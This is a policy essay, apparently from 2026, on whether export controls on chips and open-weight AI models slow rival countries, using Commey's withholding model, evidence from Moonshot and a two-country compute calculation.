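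Some calls to restrict open models are instead motivated by security risks and the theft of intellectual property. Fedasiuk describes a camp in Washington that wants to restrict or ban Chinese models on American infrastructure for these reasons. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". That same week, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A ban on using Chinese models in America would not affect the capability stock of China, Russia or Iran. Adding a company to the Entity List would affect its training capacity, because chips and other technology would be harder for it to buy.

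The June order against Anthropic shows how hard it is to control a finished model. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download and run it regardless of borders. A day after that, according to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

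The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models, and the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, which may have been all the administration wanted. The episode better supports the claim that controlling one company's models sends customers to open models.

An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt American innovation and influence. It recommends that policymakers assess each model's risks and choose a suitable way to release it, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. CEPA reports that NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a joint letter opposing a ban on open weights, and that OpenAI signed it days later. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, including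 NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them.

Washington has no practical way to stop Moonshot or other Chinese developers from publishing their model weights. Controls on American weights would therefore deny a rival a capability only if no foreign developer was about to publish an equally good model.

### When withholding a model delays a rival

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out this condition mathematically. He considers a developer that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Commey compares how these four policies affect states and other sophisticated adversaries, casual attackers, and the many scattered defenders who maintain software and networks.

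If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They may train one, steal one, distil one or download a foreign one. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. He discounts the future at a rate ρ. A group's expected access to the capability, in discounted years, is then

A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

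Because discounted access (A) rises with λ, withholding leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). Commey's illustrative values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35. At these values, adversaries wait about 13 months on average and get 2.1 discounted years of access, while defenders wait about 17 months and get 1.9. A restriction aimed at a hostile state could therefore delay a hospital's security staff longer than it delays the state.

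A release adds the most capability to whoever would have waited longest for a substitute. If the model gives a group a capability of q, publishing it raises the group's expected capability t years later by

q × e^(−λt)

If a rival would need two years on average to find a substitute, publishing the model now raises the rival's expected capability a year from now by 61% of q. The increase is 14% of q if the rival would need six months on average, and 2% if it would need three months. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit.

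Withholding the weights may still be better than publishing them, because a release could create many new casual attackers and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey shows that in a simplified version of the model, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for publishing, but the harm from casual misuse can be large enough that withholding is better however fast they substitute.

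He also considers a rival that already has an equally good model, through its own training, theft or a foreign release. Withholding then takes nothing from the rival and may leave defenders without a tool they could use. Publishing with safeguards is better if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the published model, and Δb is its other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition. Δm is the extra casual misuse, and ΔI is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. The formula has no term for the rival, so when a rival can soon train an equal model or download one, the decision depends mostly on casual misuse and on how well defenders use the model.

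Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, keeping control in 18% and publishing with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the input ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Keeping control came out best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. Nobody has measured the waiting times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, at cyber tasks, leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. But as Commey points out, this lag is not the same as the time a particular government or company needs to get a substitute working.

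In the model, controls on chips and weights seem to support each other. Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train a substitute, which lowers λ_S, and a developer achieves more by withholding its weights when λ_S is lower. If chip controls fail, withholding weights achieves little against a capable state.

In Commey's model, an actor either has a capability or lacks it, so the number of copies a rival can run doesn't matter. The model also leaves out the next generation of AI models. Because it deals almost entirely with the existing stock of capabilities, it cannot show whether chip controls are worth keeping once an AI model is public.

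### Why chips still matter after a release

Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained. Defenders of the controls, such as Khawam, generally accept this and look for chokepoints elsewhere.

Egan gives the fullest version of the argument. She expects any given level of capability to spread as methods improve, and to spread faster when developers publish weights. In her view, this does not undermine a strategy based on chips, because compute still determines who can train the next frontier model, how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its developers can do. She describes an advantage in compute as self-reinforcing, because developers also use their best models internally before they release them.

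Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Sovereign by necessity?* for countries that make neither chips nor frontier models. They argue that most of these countries can control how and where they run models and what data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries hold about 90% of the computing power. Their recommended strategy includes open weights as a hedge against losing access to American models.

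Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, called the controls "incredibly successful" and said Chinese models are close to American ones because of the companies' talent, their use of loopholes and their distillation of American models. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating these beliefs as doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame evasion if they catch up, so it is hard to think of a result that would count against its claim. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

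### Testing the capacity argument

The most direct evidence comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in November that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reports. If computing sets the pace of its work, a doubled interval would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its development computing abroad.

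Moonshot still has K3 and every other open model, and it can still read its rivals' papers, but fewer chips would delay its next model by half a year or more, as the capacity argument predicts.

However, these early reports come from unnamed sources and describe an expectation. Moonshot may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting more domestic chips or government support. The grace period for existing data centres lasts until February 2027, so Moonshot could still train a model for release in January largely on foreign chips. The release after that will be a better test. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing and still releases a major model on schedule in the summer of 2027, without falling further behind the best closed models, the capacity argument will be weaker. The reported delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is harder to interpret, because one of the sources partly blamed safeguards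 against distillation.

The resource gap between the United States and China is large. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment company Capital Group that large American technology companies will spend $791 billion on capital projects in 2026, 6.7 times the $118 billion that Chinese ones will spend. The ratio was 7.5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and reaches a similar ratio for compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

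Such figures miss some of the computing that Chinese companies use. Customs records show where chips are declared, so they leave out smuggled chips and count a chip that Moonshot rents in Malaysia as Malaysian. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a similar gap because it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. The effective ratio may therefore be lower than seven.

The lag between Chinese and leading models is shorter than a sevenfold gap in compute alone would predict. Suppose that the United States and China put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs. If better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model tenfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute would match a leading model about ten months later. If they cut it threefold a year, the lag would be about 21 months. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have recently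 trailed by four to eight months. Distillation, borrowed methods, uncounted chips or a greater concentration of Chinese chips on training could explain the difference.

The gap in performance has also been narrowing, which is the strongest evidence so far against the capacity argument. AISI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to ten months between January and September 2025, and later at four to seven months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Most of that ratio reflects the uneven distribution of venture capital, and the sevenfold figures are a better guide to computing power.

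The gap between K3 and the strongest closed models is larger on harder tests than in the averages. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking abilities in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never gained full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 of them. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the tests compared capability, and customers would normally get less help from those models.

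The argument about copies has better support. Shen (2026) blames surging demand and a shortage of computing power for Moonshot's decision to stop taking new K3 subscriptions, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that a lack of compute constrains Chinese developers, especially start-ups. He blamed both export controls and limited capital, so some of the shortage would remain if the United States lifted the controls.

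### Whether the controls fail or backfire

Critics of chip controls think the restrictions encourage efficiency gains that make them ineffective. Gupta and colleagues based their case on Hunyuan-Large, an open model that Tencent trained on H20s and released in November 2024. They called it state-of-the-art and explained that Tencent had made up for the weaker hardware with a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic, and software that split the model's weights and training data across many chips. The H20's large memory also helped. They concluded that better software makes thresholds such as TPP unreliable.

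They also found that Tencent had named the restricted A100 and H100 in papers on other models. To check whether an outsider could identify a developer's chips without such statements, they searched Tencent's published training code for clues. The code used a communication library that works only on NVIDIA chips, a number format that older NVIDIA chips lack, and a feature that NVIDIA offers only on data-centre products. These clues narrowed the possibilities to a few recent chips, but the code alone could not distinguish permitted chips from forbidden ones.

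Tencent's success with the H20 is evidence that the 2024 thresholds were too loose, but does not show that compute is unimportant. A developer that gets twice as much from each H20 would do better with ten times as many chips, or with stronger ones. American developers can use the same efficiency techniques, so the relative gap need not shrink.

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open release lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its limited compute. Most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge little for access. Many people adopt the models, and their use leads to improvements that attract more users. Outsiders had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen by the time the paper appeared. If this is right, Chinese developers get some of their research done on other people's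 chips, which rules on Chinese purchases cannot restrict. The paper does not show how much of Qwen's improvement came from those outside models, and most of them are probably small adaptations for narrow uses.

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. It recommends that the government combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. The August essay in Just Security similarly accepts that controls on chip-making equipment still impose costs, but doubts that any controls can determine who leads in AI when people around the world adapt open models.

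Controls can backfire if they give other countries a reason to buy elsewhere, a risk that worries Egan, who supports controls. China has put close to $100 billion into domestic chips through a state investment fund, and even close American allies have called for computing that does not depend on the United States. But China would probably have tried to replace American chips anyway, and its supply of advanced chips still falls well short of demand.

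Even a temporary delay may be quite valuable. If AI research speeds up as developers use stronger models, a lead of six or twelve months at the right time could matter more than a longer lead in an ordinary technology. Someone who expects steady progress over decades has more reason to agree with Wessner.

### American open models as a source of influence

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or the United States will cede the worldwide community of open-model developers to China. The leading open models already include China's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In his view, developers who build on American models adopt American safeguards and tools, so the government gives up that influence if it discourages releases.

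Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes China's practice in similar terms, comparing it to the way Huawei came to supply much of the world's telecommunications equipment. She writes that Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the services and equipment around them, and profit from the dependence that follows. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described a corresponding American aim, saying that the government has "a duty to promote American technological leadership" as well as to protect it.

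Egan favours spreading American technology, but her work contains a good objection. She writes that countries can replace one model with another fairly easily, while a data centre commits them for many years. If so, influence comes mainly from supplying the chips and buildings, and an open model adds little unless it brings customers to American hardware. Switching would cost the many companies that have adapted Qwen something, but far less than replacing a data centre.

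How much such a release would harm the United States depends on how good the model is. If an American company published a model equal to K3, China would gain almost nothing, since it already has K3, and other countries that use open models would get an American alternative. If the company published a model equal to Fable 5.2, Chinese developers would gain a better teacher model and a better coding model than K3 for their next training run. Hedlin's argument is therefore strongest for American models that match the best Chinese release and weaker for models that go far beyond it.

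### Two countries over three years

A simple calculation shows how much releases and chips each contribute. Suppose a country called Builder has a million chips and no released models to use. Another, called Borrower, has 100,000 chips, but once a year it receives a model as good as Builder's best on that day. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The number of chips doubles every year in both countries.
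- Both use half their chips to run models, and each agent occupies one chip, roughly what K3 needs on a B300.
- Both use the same share of their chips for their largest training run, so Builder's run is ten times as large.
- Methods improve threefold a year, a slow rate by current estimates, and both countries learn them immediately.
- Borrower uses the downloaded models only to do work, and does not use them to train or design its own.

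A model's strength is the number of operations used to train it, multiplied by the gain from better methods. At the start, Borrower's best home-made model has a strength of 1 and Builder's has a strength of 10. Each year, chips double and the gain from better methods triples, so both countries' home-made models become six times as strong.

| | Builder, after 1 year | Borrower, after 1 year | Builder, after 3 years | Borrower, after 3 years |
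|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 million | 200,000 | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Agents running at once | 1 million | 100,000 | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Total work done, in agent-years | 720,000 | 72,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Strength of best home-made model | 60 | 6 | 2,160 | 216 |
| Strength of best model held, just before the yearly release | 60 | 10 | 2,160 | 360 |
| Strength of best model held, just after it | 60 | 60 | 2,160 | 2,160 |

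Borrower's capability stock catches up completely with each yearly release and then falls behind until the next one. On average, its best model is six months behind Builder's. Without releases it would be about 15 months behind, which is how long its own models take to become ten times as strong. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lag would be only nine months without releases and a little under six with them.

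The releases don't increase the number of agents Borrower can run. Borrower does a tenth of Builder's work each year, and the difference in total work grows from about 650,000 agent-years after one year to 4.5 million after three. If the releases stopped after the third year, Borrower would keep the last model it received, but it would need 15 months to develop its own model of equal quality, and by then Builder would be 15 months ahead.

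Some of the assumptions favour Builder. If Borrower used the released models as teachers and so needed only a quarter of the compute, its lag without new releases would shrink from 15 months to about six, at least until the teachers became too old to help. Other assumptions favour Borrower. In practice, released models trail the best closed ones. Builder would also probably keep some of its methods secret, and Borrower's own models would then fall further behind every year.

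China resembles neither country exactly. It has perhaps a seventh of America's chips, and it makes most of the best released models itself. Iran is closer to Borrower, although it has far less than a tenth of the chips of any leading country. A new Chinese release gives Iran a model it could not have trained itself, and American chip controls mainly limit how many agents Iran can run.

The number of agents may not matter to a government that fears a single ability. Finding flaws in widely used software takes a few hundred agents at most, and Borrower can run 100,000 after the first year. To deny Borrower that ability, Builder would have to prevent the release or fix the software before Borrower's agents find the flaws.
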